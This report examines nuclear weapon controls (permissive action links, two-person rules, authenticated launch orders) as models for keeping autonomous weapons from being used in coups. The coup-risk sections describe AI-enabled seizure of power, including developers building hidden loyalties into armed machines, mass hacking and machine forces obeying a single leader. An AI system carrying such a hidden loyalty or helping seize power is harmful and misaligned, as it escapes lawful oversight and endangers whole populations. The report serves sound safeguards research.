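# Nuclear Launch Locks and Two-Person Rules as Models for Coup-Resistant Autonomous Weapons

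## Nuclear use control, coups and autonomous weapons: the background

Nuclear use control is the set of devices and procedures a state uses to try to ensure that its nuclear weapons will detonate if a valid order is given, and only then. It includes coded locks on the weapons, rules against anyone working on them alone, and secret codes that show an order is genuine. The nuclear states have added these controls piecemeal since about 1960, mostly because they feared theft and officers acting without orders.

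More recently, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argued that armed robots and drones able to replace soldiers could let one person or a small group seize a country by force. Nuclear states have more than sixty years of practice at keeping weapons available to the government while preventing a faction from using them, so their methods are a natural place to look for a remedy.

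### Always and never

An American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook on the nuclear stockpile. The conflict between the two demands is the always/never problem. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, describe it in terms of where weapons are kept and who holds the codes. To survive a surprise attack, a force should scatter its weapons, keep them moving and give its commanders authority in advance, but to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands, it should store them in a few guarded places and hold the codes elsewhere.

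The "never" requirement nearly failed in 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs were set to "safe", but the breakup pulled out safing pins and started the fuzing sequence, steps that normally need a human hand. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts this from a declassified laboratory report. In the bomb that came closest to exploding, the arming switch stayed at "safe" and prevented the detonation. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). The second bomb was not close to exploding. It fell without a working parachute,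 so its timer never started the high-voltage battery needed for arming, and the impact damaged switch contacts needed for detonation. But the impact also turned the switch's indicator to "armed", so a crash could trip the same type of switch that had kept the first bomb safe.

Failures of "always" are harder to document because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The best evidence comes from tests. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that a third of the weapon designs that entered the American stockpile after 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Nuclear testing revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases, and in every case the experts had thought the weapon reliable when it entered service. Warheads for the Poseidon submarine missile and the ground-launched cruise missile exploded with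 less force than their designers had predicted, which the designers could not explain, though this is a much less serious failure than not exploding. Miller and colleagues worked at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and were arguing against tighter limits on testing, so they had a reason to emphasize defects. Even so, they judged the stockpile of 1987 highly reliable.

A working weapon can also fail the "always" test if the order to use it never arrives, or arrives in a form the crew cannot accept. Sokolski and Tertrais report that when Lyndon Johnson became president in late 1963, the director of the White House Military Office found that nobody had updated the authenticator codes for six months. Planners worried more about a president who was dead or out of contact. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances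 if there was no time to get his decision. Feaver and Geers call this pre-delegation in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, and note that as many as seven senior commanders held such authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

Pre-delegation helps "always" at the expense of "never". The political scientist Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability between rivals when they pass the ability to use nuclear weapons down to lower commanders early in a crisis. Feaver and Geers also see a domestic problem. They add a third demand to "always" and "never", that nuclear weapons should be under much tighter civilian control than ordinary arms, and pre-delegation strains this demand too. The third demand matters most for coups, because a general who can fire without permission satisfies "always" but escapes civilian control.

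### The three questions of use control

The US Department of Energy's *Use Control* definition covers systems, devices and procedures that allow timely authorized use of a nuclear explosive "while precluding or delaying" unauthorized detonation. Because delay is enough, a lock need not hold forever if it holds until troops can retake the weapon. Use control in this sense deals with people who mean to set the weapon off, unlike safety, which deals with accidents like the one at Goldsboro. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures against deliberate arming, launch or release "except when directed by competent authority", but in a coup the two sides are fighting over who that authority is.

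Any scheme of use control has to answer three separate questions.

Who may order the use of nuclear weapons is a matter of law and politics that no device can settle. In practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority appears to rest with a single head of state, according to the historian Wellerstein (2020). In the United States, the president has sole authority, and the law requires no second signature.

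The people who physically control a weapon may be able to do far more with it than the law allows. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, the commanders of American and Soviet missile submarines could technically launch without any outside input until the early 1990s, and British commanders still could in 2013. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress discovered that one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was all that protected American nuclear weapons in Europe against theft or unauthorized use. That discovery led to the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The United States also applies a two-person rule, which requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorized step by the other.

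A weapon or its crew needs a way to tell a valid order from a false one. Charles de Gaulle thought that his commanders would recognize his voice. American missile and bomber crews now wait for a code that arrives from outside with the order. The code is good evidence that the sender has it, but no evidence that the sender is entitled to it or that the order is lawful. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with pre-delegated authority to act when the president cannot must have everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order, and can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command.

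A state can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. British submarines are the clearest example. The government had the right to order a launch, but the crew had the ability to carry one out, so government control depended on the crew's discipline.

### Why a few soldiers can be enough

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group that uses or threatens force. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and cite three in which the attacking force was tiny. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They date the Gabonese coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops restored M'Ba to office within days. That reversal supports their point that small forces win when nobody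 intervenes. All three cases are extremes from young states with small armies, so they show how small a successful force can be rather than what size is typical.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why the rest of an army would stand aside. Soldiers do not want to kill their own countrymen and want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Before the coup, even those who dislike the government expect the army to defend it, so they defend it too. The plotters have to change that expectation quickly. They take the radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the senior generals are with them. They also occupy buildings that people associate with power. Sometimes they call the top officers to a meeting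 and tell them that everyone present has already agreed, which starts to become true if nobody objects.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the loyal two-thirds of an army should beat the rebellious third. Davidson agreed, if the loyal soldiers know that the others are loyal. If they are unsure, he thinks a tenth of the army could succeed, even if most of the rest privately oppose it. Davidson and colleagues list other reasons soldiers might not resist: fear of bloodshed, threats against key commanders, confusion that lasts until it is too late to act, and inertia.

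The plotters still need people willing to carry out their orders, even if only a few. According to this account, military coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

### What automation would change

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By this definition, a weapon can have a great deal of freedom in choosing targets and still be unable to refuse an order to fight.

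Davidson and colleagues mainly argue that automated forces would remove the need for soldiers' cooperation in a coup. Human soldiers have to be persuaded, deceived or frightened into taking part, and people at any level may refuse, whereas robots that obey one commander would follow the order. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so the danger could arise before the whole army was automated. They describe several ways someone could gain control of such a force. Its designers might make it give too much weight to one leader's orders, a developer might build in a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, or an attacker might hack many machines at once. A group with far better AI than anyone else might also build its own robot force in secret.

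The argument rests on strong, openly stated assumptions: that armed forces have widely deployed machines that completely replace human soldiers, and that AI is much more capable than anything that existed when the paper was written in April 2025. A drone that finds its own target after launch already counts as an autonomous weapon, but people still have to decide to launch it, and usually to transport and arm it too. Any of them can refuse. This check would probably weaken gradually as machines took over these jobs, and disappear only when a commander's order could reach a sufficient force without going through anyone else.

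Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about this, but think that competition with rival powers, or a war, could push them into hasty deployment. This is a forecast that the history of coups cannot confirm. They give more concrete reasons to doubt an alternative safeguard, which is to train the machines to refuse unlawful orders. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law requires. A machine may know little about the situation and be easy to mislead. Officers may be unwilling to trust it with such judgments, and a plotter with good AI advice could search for a legal loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Davidson and colleagues still want military AI to follow the law. Their other candidate rules include requiring several high-ranking officials to approve orders, possibly with a judicial veto.

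A coup may succeed even if most machines refuse to join it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson remarks that a plotter might need only 10 percent of the machines, so long as the other 90 percent do nothing in a chaotic crisis. A robot that freezes until someone approves its orders would therefore help the plotters as much as a battalion that stays in its barracks.

### Three kinds of seizure

It matters a good deal who seizes control. In a coup by subordinates, officers or officials turn the forces under them against the government. In a self-coup, a sitting leader takes unlawful power. Davidson's example in the AXRP interview is Venezuela, where those in power turned a long-standing democracy into an authoritarian state over the years. In a seizure by outsiders, people outside the chain of command get hold of the weapons. They could be terrorists at a depot, foreign hackers or the head of a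 company that built a hidden loyalty into the weapons.

Nuclear controls do not work equally well against all three.

| Control | Coup by subordinates | Self-coup | Seizure by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Stops plotters who lack the code | Little help if the leader can have the code released | Stops or delays thieves |
| Two-person rule | Stops one disloyal person, but not two who agree | Little help if both accept the leader's order as valid | Weak against attackers who overpower or coerce both |
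| Authenticated orders | Stops forged orders unless the plotters hold the codes | No help, since the leader's message is genuine | Stops impostors unless they have stolen the codes |
| Armed guards | Depends on which side the guards take | Little help if the guards obey the leader | The main defence |

Nuclear use controls are weakest against self-coups. In a state where one person has sole authority, the controls are designed to carry out that person's orders faithfully and block everyone else's. They help protect a government from a disloyal colonel, but if a president tries to stay in office unlawfully, the only remaining safeguard is that subordinates may refuse orders, and a fully automated force would have no such subordinates.

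A remedy would have to give the power to refuse to other people, whose consent the machine needs before it acts and whom the leader cannot simply replace. Some actions involving nuclear weapons already require more than one person, though mostly among crews and at storage sites. Could an order to an armed machine also require several independent approvals?

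## How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, even if they have captured it. American engineers developed it in the early 1960s, when the United States had loaded nuclear weapons onto its allies' aircraft and had very little to stop those aircraft from taking off.

### Weapons on allied runways

In late 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), reprints an account of German and Turkish aircraft standing on the runway with working nuclear weapons aboard and an allied pilot in the cockpit, ready to leave at the first warning. At the German base, someone asked the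 lone sentry, who carried a carbine, what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying "shoot at those things and don't worry about it".

The Jupiter missiles in Italy had a somewhat better arrangement, in which an American officer held a key that the Italians needed for firing. Congressman Chet Holifield thought this was a charade and told a closed session of the committee in February 1961 that the Italians had only to hit the officer with a blackjack to get the key, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013). A code that the guards have never been told avoids this weakness, because attackers can't force them to reveal it.

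On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160, or NSAM 160. It committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had dispersed or would disperse to NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike. An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, listed four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

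- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force

Wiesner thought that existing precautions already dealt with the deranged individual, at least in part. The equipment of 1962 could not deal with forcible seizure. Dealing with it fully would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. A military coup could involve either of the last two problems, so the first locks were at best a partial answer to one of them.

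Sources disagree about whom Kennedy most wanted to restrain. *Nuclear Command and Control* presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis and says that fear of a crazed American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. But the order came four months before the crisis, and the list ran from easy to hard, so the top item wasn't necessarily the main concern. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, and Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, both treat the allies as the original worry. The cheapest of Wiesner's five options supports this view, since it covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the most expensive option, at about $23 million, which also put locks on American forces' weapons, including those on aircraft carriers in European waters.

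### Interrupting the arming circuit

A January 1961 Los Alamos memo by Agnew describes how a prototype would work. The designers would bury a small decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon and run a cable from it to a connector near an access door. A switch in the decoder would interrupt circuits that the weapon needs for arming. To unlock the weapon, an operator would attach a control unit to the connector and send a coded signal. If the signal matched the setting inside, the switch would complete the circuits. Otherwise the circuits would stay interrupted, and the weapon would be inert even though everything else in it worked.

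Entering the right code only unlocks the weapon. The crew must still arm it and deliver it in the normal way.

Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a security clearance, assembled the public evidence on PALs. He advises designers of access controls to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it". Nuclear weapons suit this approach because a nuclear explosion requires electrical energy to reach the detonators, and the designers can control how it gets there. Bellovin also infers that the lock must not contain the secret that opens it, or a thief could learn how to arm the weapon by taking the lock apart.

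The inner workings of the later locks are not public. Official documents and former officials establish that PALs take numerical codes and that too many wrong entries disable the newer ones. They also describe a tamper-resistant skin around the mechanism. Bellovin proposes two designs, which he labels as conjecture, for how the code acts on the weapon's internal parts. In the first, the lock operates switches on the high-voltage path, using rotors like those of wartime cipher machines in the early models and a microprocessor in the recent ones. In the second, the code decrypts some of the weapon's control program or timing data. He found no published evidence for encrypted detonation timing and saw practical difficulties with it. The 1961 memo fits the switching design better, though it places the break earlier in the arming process than he had guessed. Because the memo describes a prototype,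 it is weak evidence about locks built twenty years later. Bellovin concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

The Department of Energy's order *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs*, dated August 2026, restricts access to the designs of permissive action links and to their known weaknesses. Officials have been more open about the general method. According to Bellovin, the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, which suggests that officials did not expect that knowing the principle would help anyone open a lock without its code.

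### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

Wiesner proposed fitting aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles with an electromechanical lock that had a preset number. For bombs that were hard to refit, he suggested a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a separate part the crew needed to arm the bomb. The plugs would be kept in self-destructing safes. He had no proposal for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile that might be deployed far forward.

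The earliest combination locks had three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half the combination, a practice called split knowledge. The electromechanical and electronic locks that followed are designated by letter. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists them from A to F, with no entry for E.

| Lock | Code | Wrong attempts | Main additions |
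|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Unlimited | Number that two people can share |
| Category A | 4 digits | Unlimited | Coded switch that a portable unit opens |
| Category B | 4 digits | Limited in later versions | Unlocking from the cockpit; relocking; changing the code |
| Category C | 6 digits, one code | Limited | Longer code |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | Limited | Codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
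| Category F | 12 digits, several codes | Limited | Longer code |

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. At ten seconds a try, someone with unlimited attempts could try them all in about 28 hours. Elliott explains that the designers of category A assumed the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands, where a rogue officer would not get the chance to try every number. A thief would get that chance unless the lock limited the number of attempts, which helps a great deal even with short codes. If a lock allowed five tries, a guesser's chance would be 1 in 2,000 with four digits and 1 in 200,000 with six.

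With twelve digits, the chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 200 billion, which is far more protection than guessing alone requires. *Nuclear Command and Control* links the growth in code length to more complicated arming options. It also reports that the weapons laboratories found people could not use codes longer than twelve digits under battlefield conditions.

The options became complicated because a single code for the whole arsenal would be dangerous. Technicians sometimes have to expose a lock, for example to replace its power supply, and could learn the code that unlocks every weapon. A different code for every weapon would avoid this, but a president would have to get thousands of codes to the right crews during a war. The compromise was a group code, which opens a small batch of weapons. A category D or F lock accepts several codes, so one transmission can release all the nuclear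 artillery in Germany, say, and leave everything else locked. Training codes make a weapon respond as if it had been unlocked but leave it locked.

Operators can also change the codes, which is called rekeying. This is necessary after a false alarm in which headquarters has sent out real codes and then stood the forces down, because too many people then know the codes. A government that suspected plotters of having a code could cancel it in the same way, provided that loyal technicians could still get to the weapons.

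It should also be impossible to derive a master code from the code for one weapon. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that American systems now use public-key cryptography for this, in which the key that encrypts a message or checks its signature differs from the key that decrypts or signs it. Bellovin found no sign of it in the PALs themselves. Codes of six or twelve digits are much too short for any known public-key system, and a prototype public-key PAL built in the late 1980s never entered service. Both accounts could be right if the public-key step takes place in the command system, before anyone enters a short code into the weapon.

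### Getting around the lock

Someone who has stolen a bomb and has time and tools to work on it would probably try to bypass the lock rather than guess the code, much as car thieves used to connect the wires behind the ignition lock. The first PALs were vulnerable to this because they were only attached to the weapon's circuits, though Bellovin describes bypassing them as possible but difficult. Some carried false markings to mislead anyone who did not have the manual. That may work against terrorists, but officers staging a coup would have the manual or could order someone who had it to help.

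In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory switched from trying to build an indestructible lock to making the weapon useless if anybody interfered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could be done, and the approach went into weapons with category D and F locks. If someone tries to bypass the lock or enters too many wrong codes, the weapon stops working permanently and has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

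The 1996 Department of Defense manual distinguishes two ways of disabling a weapon. An active protection system detects tampering and disables critical parts automatically. Command disablement must be triggered by a person, so guards who are about to lose a weapon can disable it first. In a coup, whether the guards do this depends on which side they support.

Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), a short history of the PAL, reported the belief that a thief without the code could not detonate a weapon protected this way, even with a full set of drawings and the technical skill of a national laboratory. *Nuclear Command and Control* treats this as the designers' goal. Outsiders cannot test whether the weapons meet it, and the Department of Defense claims only that a PAL will "delay" unauthorized acts, though delay may be all that a government facing a coup needs.

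The designers also have to plan for a hostile government that would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. They have to protect the equipment that stores the codes as well. In one test of a control device carried on airborne command posts, it blew itself up as intended, but fragments of its memory chip a millimetre across survived. Programmers then rewrote the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimetre apart.

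These protections also make the weapon easier to disable, so the always/never problem recurs within a single device. Anyone who can reach the keypad can enter wrong codes until the weapon disables itself, which might be enough for plotters who want to disarm the government. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) says the controls must prevent "denial of authorized use" as well as unauthorized use.

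### Accidents and adversaries

Devices other than PALs keep a bomb from exploding in a crash or fire. Sensors, for example, block detonation unless the weapon undergoes the physical sequence of a real attack, such as spin and changes in altitude. The political scientist Feaver (2017) explained that dropping the weapon will therefore not set it off. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) lists safety, security and use control as separate parts of "surety".

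The strong link, a safety switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators, shows the difference between protecting a weapon against accidents and protecting it against people. It closes only on receiving a particular pattern of 24 signals, and a single wrong signal makes it lock up. Although this resembles a coded lock, the pattern is unclassified, as Bellovin points out. It does not need to be secret, because it only has to be a pattern that no plausible accident, such as a lightning strike or a fuel fire, will produce. A person who knows the pattern can send it, so protecting the weapon against people requires a code that they do not have.

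Safety devices give some protection against misuse. Elliott notes that a thief would have to launch a warhead in the expected way to satisfy its sensors, and that strong links make it harder to fire a weapon without the proper signals. A faction that has captured both the missile and its warhead would not face these obstacles. The switch that prevented the Goldsboro explosion was designed to let the crew arm the bomb, so it would not have stopped a crew that had decided to do so.

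### The code and the order

An enabling code unlocks the weapon, while an authorization message is the order to use it, with evidence that the order came from the proper authority. Popular accounts tend to confuse the two and describe the president as having a "launch code" that does both.

According to Bellovin, the card that an American president carries and the briefcase known as the football contain authorization codes but not PAL codes. President Carter once sent his card to the dry cleaner's in a suit. Whoever found it had part of what an impostor would need to give an order in the president's name, but could not have unlocked a bomb. An officer who has learned a PAL code can unlock a weapon, but has no order to show to anyone whose help is needed to fire it.

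*Nuclear Command and Control* sums up the American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". The president or a lawful successor must have authorized use of the weapon, the weapon must have sensed the right physical conditions, and the officer in charge must unambiguously command its use. A bomber, for example, may take off with its weapons locked. The crew receives an order by radio and authenticates it. The message may include the PAL code, which the crew enters from the cockpit. The crew then arms and releases the bomb, and the bomb's sensors check that it is falling as it should.

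In some aircraft, the crew cannot unlock the PALs from the cockpit. Elliott writes that B-1 bomber crews had to unlock them before takeoff for this reason. A separate coded switch prevented the crew from releasing the bomb in flight, and its code could stay on the ground until it was needed. The Department of Defense describes similar switches for cruise missiles and intercontinental missiles. A weapon with an open PAL may therefore still be under control, but only if there is another barrier and someone else has its code.

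If a weapon could verify that an order came from the president, the distinction between code and order would largely disappear. Digital signatures, a public-key method of proving who sent a message, would make this possible in principle. But Bellovin gives the rate of extremely-low-frequency radio to submerged submarines as one bit a minute, so even a short signature of 320 bits would take more than five hours to arrive. He suspects that the US National Security Agency invented digital signatures in the 1960s because of NSAM 160. A retired chief cryptographer of the agency had said that the memorandum was the basis for its work on public-key cryptography, but Bellovin found nothing conclusive in the declassified record.

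### Slow adoption

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's highest priority. The armed forces were less eager. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a weapon might stay locked when they needed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Wiesner had tried to address the fear about locked weapons in his memo. He thought the hardware was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that getting the number to the crews was a problem of communication and management. The name, which Bellovin says was originally "prohibited action link", was itself a concession.

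The generals came to accept locks because locks let them spread their weapons more widely. Soviet troops might capture and fire an unlocked nuclear shell near the front line. Locks reduced that risk, so commanders could move weapons forward and the government could station them with allies it did not entirely trust. Elliott finds it ironic that a device for restraining the use of nuclear weapons encouraged their spread. The net effect on the risk of a coup is hard to judge, because more units had nuclear weapons within reach but each weapon was harder to use.

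Installing PALs took decades. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974, and Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff that year between the army and the air force of one of those countries over American nuclear weapons. He is unsure of the details, but such a standoff is close to the kind of coup this report considers. In 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. Minuteman missiles in the United States had locks, but the code was reportedly all zeros until 1977.

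Most navy weapons had no PAL. Weapons at sea were unlikely to be captured and were not in foreign custody, and a submarine that could not receive a code could not retaliate. The navy relied instead on procedures that needed the cooperation of much of the crew, and added a coded control to its submarine missiles only by 1997. Elliott's survey of the arsenal in about 2005 shows the same priorities. Bombs for fighter aircraft, the kind deployed with allies, had category F locks, while those for the B-2, which flies from American soil, had category D locks.

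### What a correct code proves

A PAL opens only when someone enters the right code, whether that person is a president or a colonel holding the president's staff at gunpoint. Mutinous troops who overrun a depot cannot use the bombs there if the codes are kept elsewhere. But if they capture the headquarters that holds the codes, or its commander joins them, they can unlock the bombs just as the government could.

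Much therefore depends on who holds the codes, which Wiesner left open in his memo. He wrote that any level of command could hold them, and that in an emergency the American officer guarding the weapon could have them. That would make the weapon as ready to use as it was in 1962, but also as weakly controlled, when a blackjack was enough to overcome the safeguards. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes nuclear use, while the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

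Elliott concludes that a small group of officers with the right clearances and positions will probably always be able to launch, disable or steal a nuclear weapon, but that outsiders would find it much harder. A lock cannot do much to stop people who are supposed to have the code, but a state can arrange their work so that none of them can act alone.

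## Two-person rules and where they stop

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together, so that neither can complete a task alone. Nuclear forces apply it wherever one disloyal, deranged or careless person could do great harm, both when technicians service a warhead and when officers launch a missile.

### What counts as two people

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction to American units that handle nuclear weapons, sets out who can form a two-person team. Both members must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which continually checks the health, conduct and finances of people who work with nuclear weapons, and their unit must have assigned them both to the task. Each must know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong, and must then step in to stop it. Being alone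 near a weapon with an opportunity to tamper with it is a violation, even if the person touches nothing.

A sentry standing beside a technician doesn't satisfy the two-person rule, because the sentry wouldn't recognize a wrong step. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars from two-person teams anyone with access to secret information on how to bypass a weapon's protections. Such a person could presumably do something harmful that a partner would mistake for routine work.

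During maintenance, one person could often do the damage alone, so the two-person rule depends on the second person watching and intervening. Launch equipment physically requires two operators, so a partner who freezes in fear will block a launch, but the same reaction during maintenance may let a saboteur continue.

Split knowledge, as in the four-digit combination locks, divides a secret rather than a task. The two holders don't have to watch each other or even meet, but anyone who learns both halves can act alone from then on. Splitting the code also makes it easier for each holder to guess the other half. Someone who knows two of the four digits has only 100 possibilities left. At ten seconds a try, trying them all would take about 17 minutes, compared with 28 hours for someone who knows none of the digits.

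Confirmation is weaker than either. If one officer reads out a code and another repeats it, they will probably catch a mistake. But if the first officer can go ahead whatever the second says, the second has no power to refuse.

### Two keys and two votes

The American Minuteman missile has the best-documented launch procedure. A squadron consists of 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, with two officers on duty in each. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have worked at one of these centres, Delta One. An alarm sounds and the officers receive a coded message. They check that it is authentic, open a safe and each take out a launch key. They then count down and turn their keys together. The key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both at once.

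The safe has two combination locks, and neither officer can open it alone, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016). Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that crews on more recent consoles must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the launch mechanism still needed two operators when officers demonstrated it to journalists that February.

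Each two-person crew can cast only one launch vote. For an immediate launch, the missiles need a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), two ground crews, or four people, are therefore enough to launch if they also have the unlock code, which normally arrives only with the president's order.

A launch centre can also send an inhibit command, which suspends a launch that another centre has ordered. Crews test the command every day with the real inhibit code. To keep a traitor from using it to disarm the squadron, the designers let a second launch vote override it. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a declassified study from the year before the first missiles were due to enter service, explains the reasoning.

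| Commands the missiles receive | Result in the 1961 design |
|---|---|
| Launch votes from two centres | Immediate launch |
| A launch vote from one centre and nothing else | Launch after six hours |
| A launch vote from one centre, then an inhibit | Hold, until another centre votes to launch |

The six-hour delay was meant for a war in which only one launch centre had survived. In peacetime, it would give the other four crews time to notice a rogue vote and inhibit it. In 2005, Elliott still described a delay of several hours.

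The committee was more worried about the hold that followed an inhibit. The missiles stayed primed until somebody visited every silo, and one more vote would fire them. The other crews would be tense and expecting an order, and one of them might respond to any message that sounded urgent. "A psychotic can now act effectively," the committee wrote. It recommended that the missiles return to normal automatically after a short delay.

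The voting system makes it hard for one crew to launch on its own, but it also makes it hard for a few crews to block a launch. Any two of the five centres can launch, so at least four crews would have to withhold their votes to block an order. One of them would also have to inhibit the fifth crew's vote before its delay ran out, and the airborne command post could still supply the missing vote. Wiese presents this as a strength because several centres can override one that tries to stop an authorized launch.

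An inhibit command also has to reach the missiles. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes on 23 October 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the fault affected all five of the squadron's launch centres and that a mechanical part had probably failed. If inhibit commands used the same network, the crews could not have relied on them during the outage. When a silo loses contact with the launch centres, it eventually accepts commands from the airborne post by default. This makes sense if an enemy has destroyed the centres, but it would also give plotters who controlled the aircraft a reason to cut the cables.

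### Many hands on a submarine

A missile submarine needs far more people to launch than a land-based launch centre does. Officers authenticate the order with codes from a safe that takes two keys to open. The weapons officer controls another safe, which contains the firing trigger. Most of the remaining crew must bring the boat to the right depth, speed and attitude before it can fire. Blair and colleagues put the whole process at 15 to 20 minutes, compared with two to seven for land-based missiles.

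This would stop a lone captain whose crew thought the order was false. But most sailors never see the message. A helmsman who holds the boat at launch depth relies on the captain and a few other officers to confirm that the order is genuine. Far fewer people can therefore judge the order than are needed to carry it out.

Elliott adds that a crew could in theory conspire to launch, because the procedure did not strictly require an outside code. The Navy's coded control should make this harder. Blair and colleagues write that crews now do not receive the unlock codes until an order arrives.

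### How far the two are independent

If one officer in a thousand were willing to join an unauthorized launch, and two officers decided independently, the chance that both would join would be one in a million. But a Minuteman crew consists of a commander and a deputy who usually work together. If one deputy in ten would go along with a commander who had already decided, the chance of an unauthorized launch that starts with the commander would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good data for the real ones.

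The U.S. Air Force committee made the same objection in 1961. It said that calculations that assume independence are not appropriate for people in similar environments, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. The committee did not know how likely collusion was, but because 50 missiles might go at once, it suggested requiring more than two people to take part. It also considered stationing an officer beside every silo to switch the missile on, but the Air Force estimated that this would double operating costs over five years. The committee settled for a separate enabling switch in the launch centre, which was much cheaper but put the extra safeguard in the same room as the people it was supposed to check.

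Training deliberately weakens independent judgement further. Crews practise until their response to a valid message is automatic. According to a University of Arkansas Press publication, they have a saying that if the cook brings a launch message with your lunch and it authenticates, you act on it. The reliability programme also removes people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. So when two officers agree to launch, their agreement is good evidence that the message matched the codes, but very weak evidence that both thought the order was right.

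Mutual observation has gaps too. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, from the mid-1970s one of the two crew members could sleep during an alert, and the Air Force had to modify the equipment so that the other could not launch alone. The rule's two aims can also conflict. The 1961 committee wanted a wall between the officers during a launch so that neither could coerce the other, but a wall also stops them from watching each other. That is acceptable at a console that needs two operators, though it would not be in a workshop.

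A two-person rule may not stop someone who works on the equipment. The committee found that one person could reach the decoders in a silo during maintenance, learn the launch codes and, with enough time, generate both votes and fire all of the squadron's missiles. The decoder could check that two valid signals had arrived, but not how many people had sent them. The committee recommended sending several guards with every maintenance team and making the codes erase themselves when someone opened the equipment.

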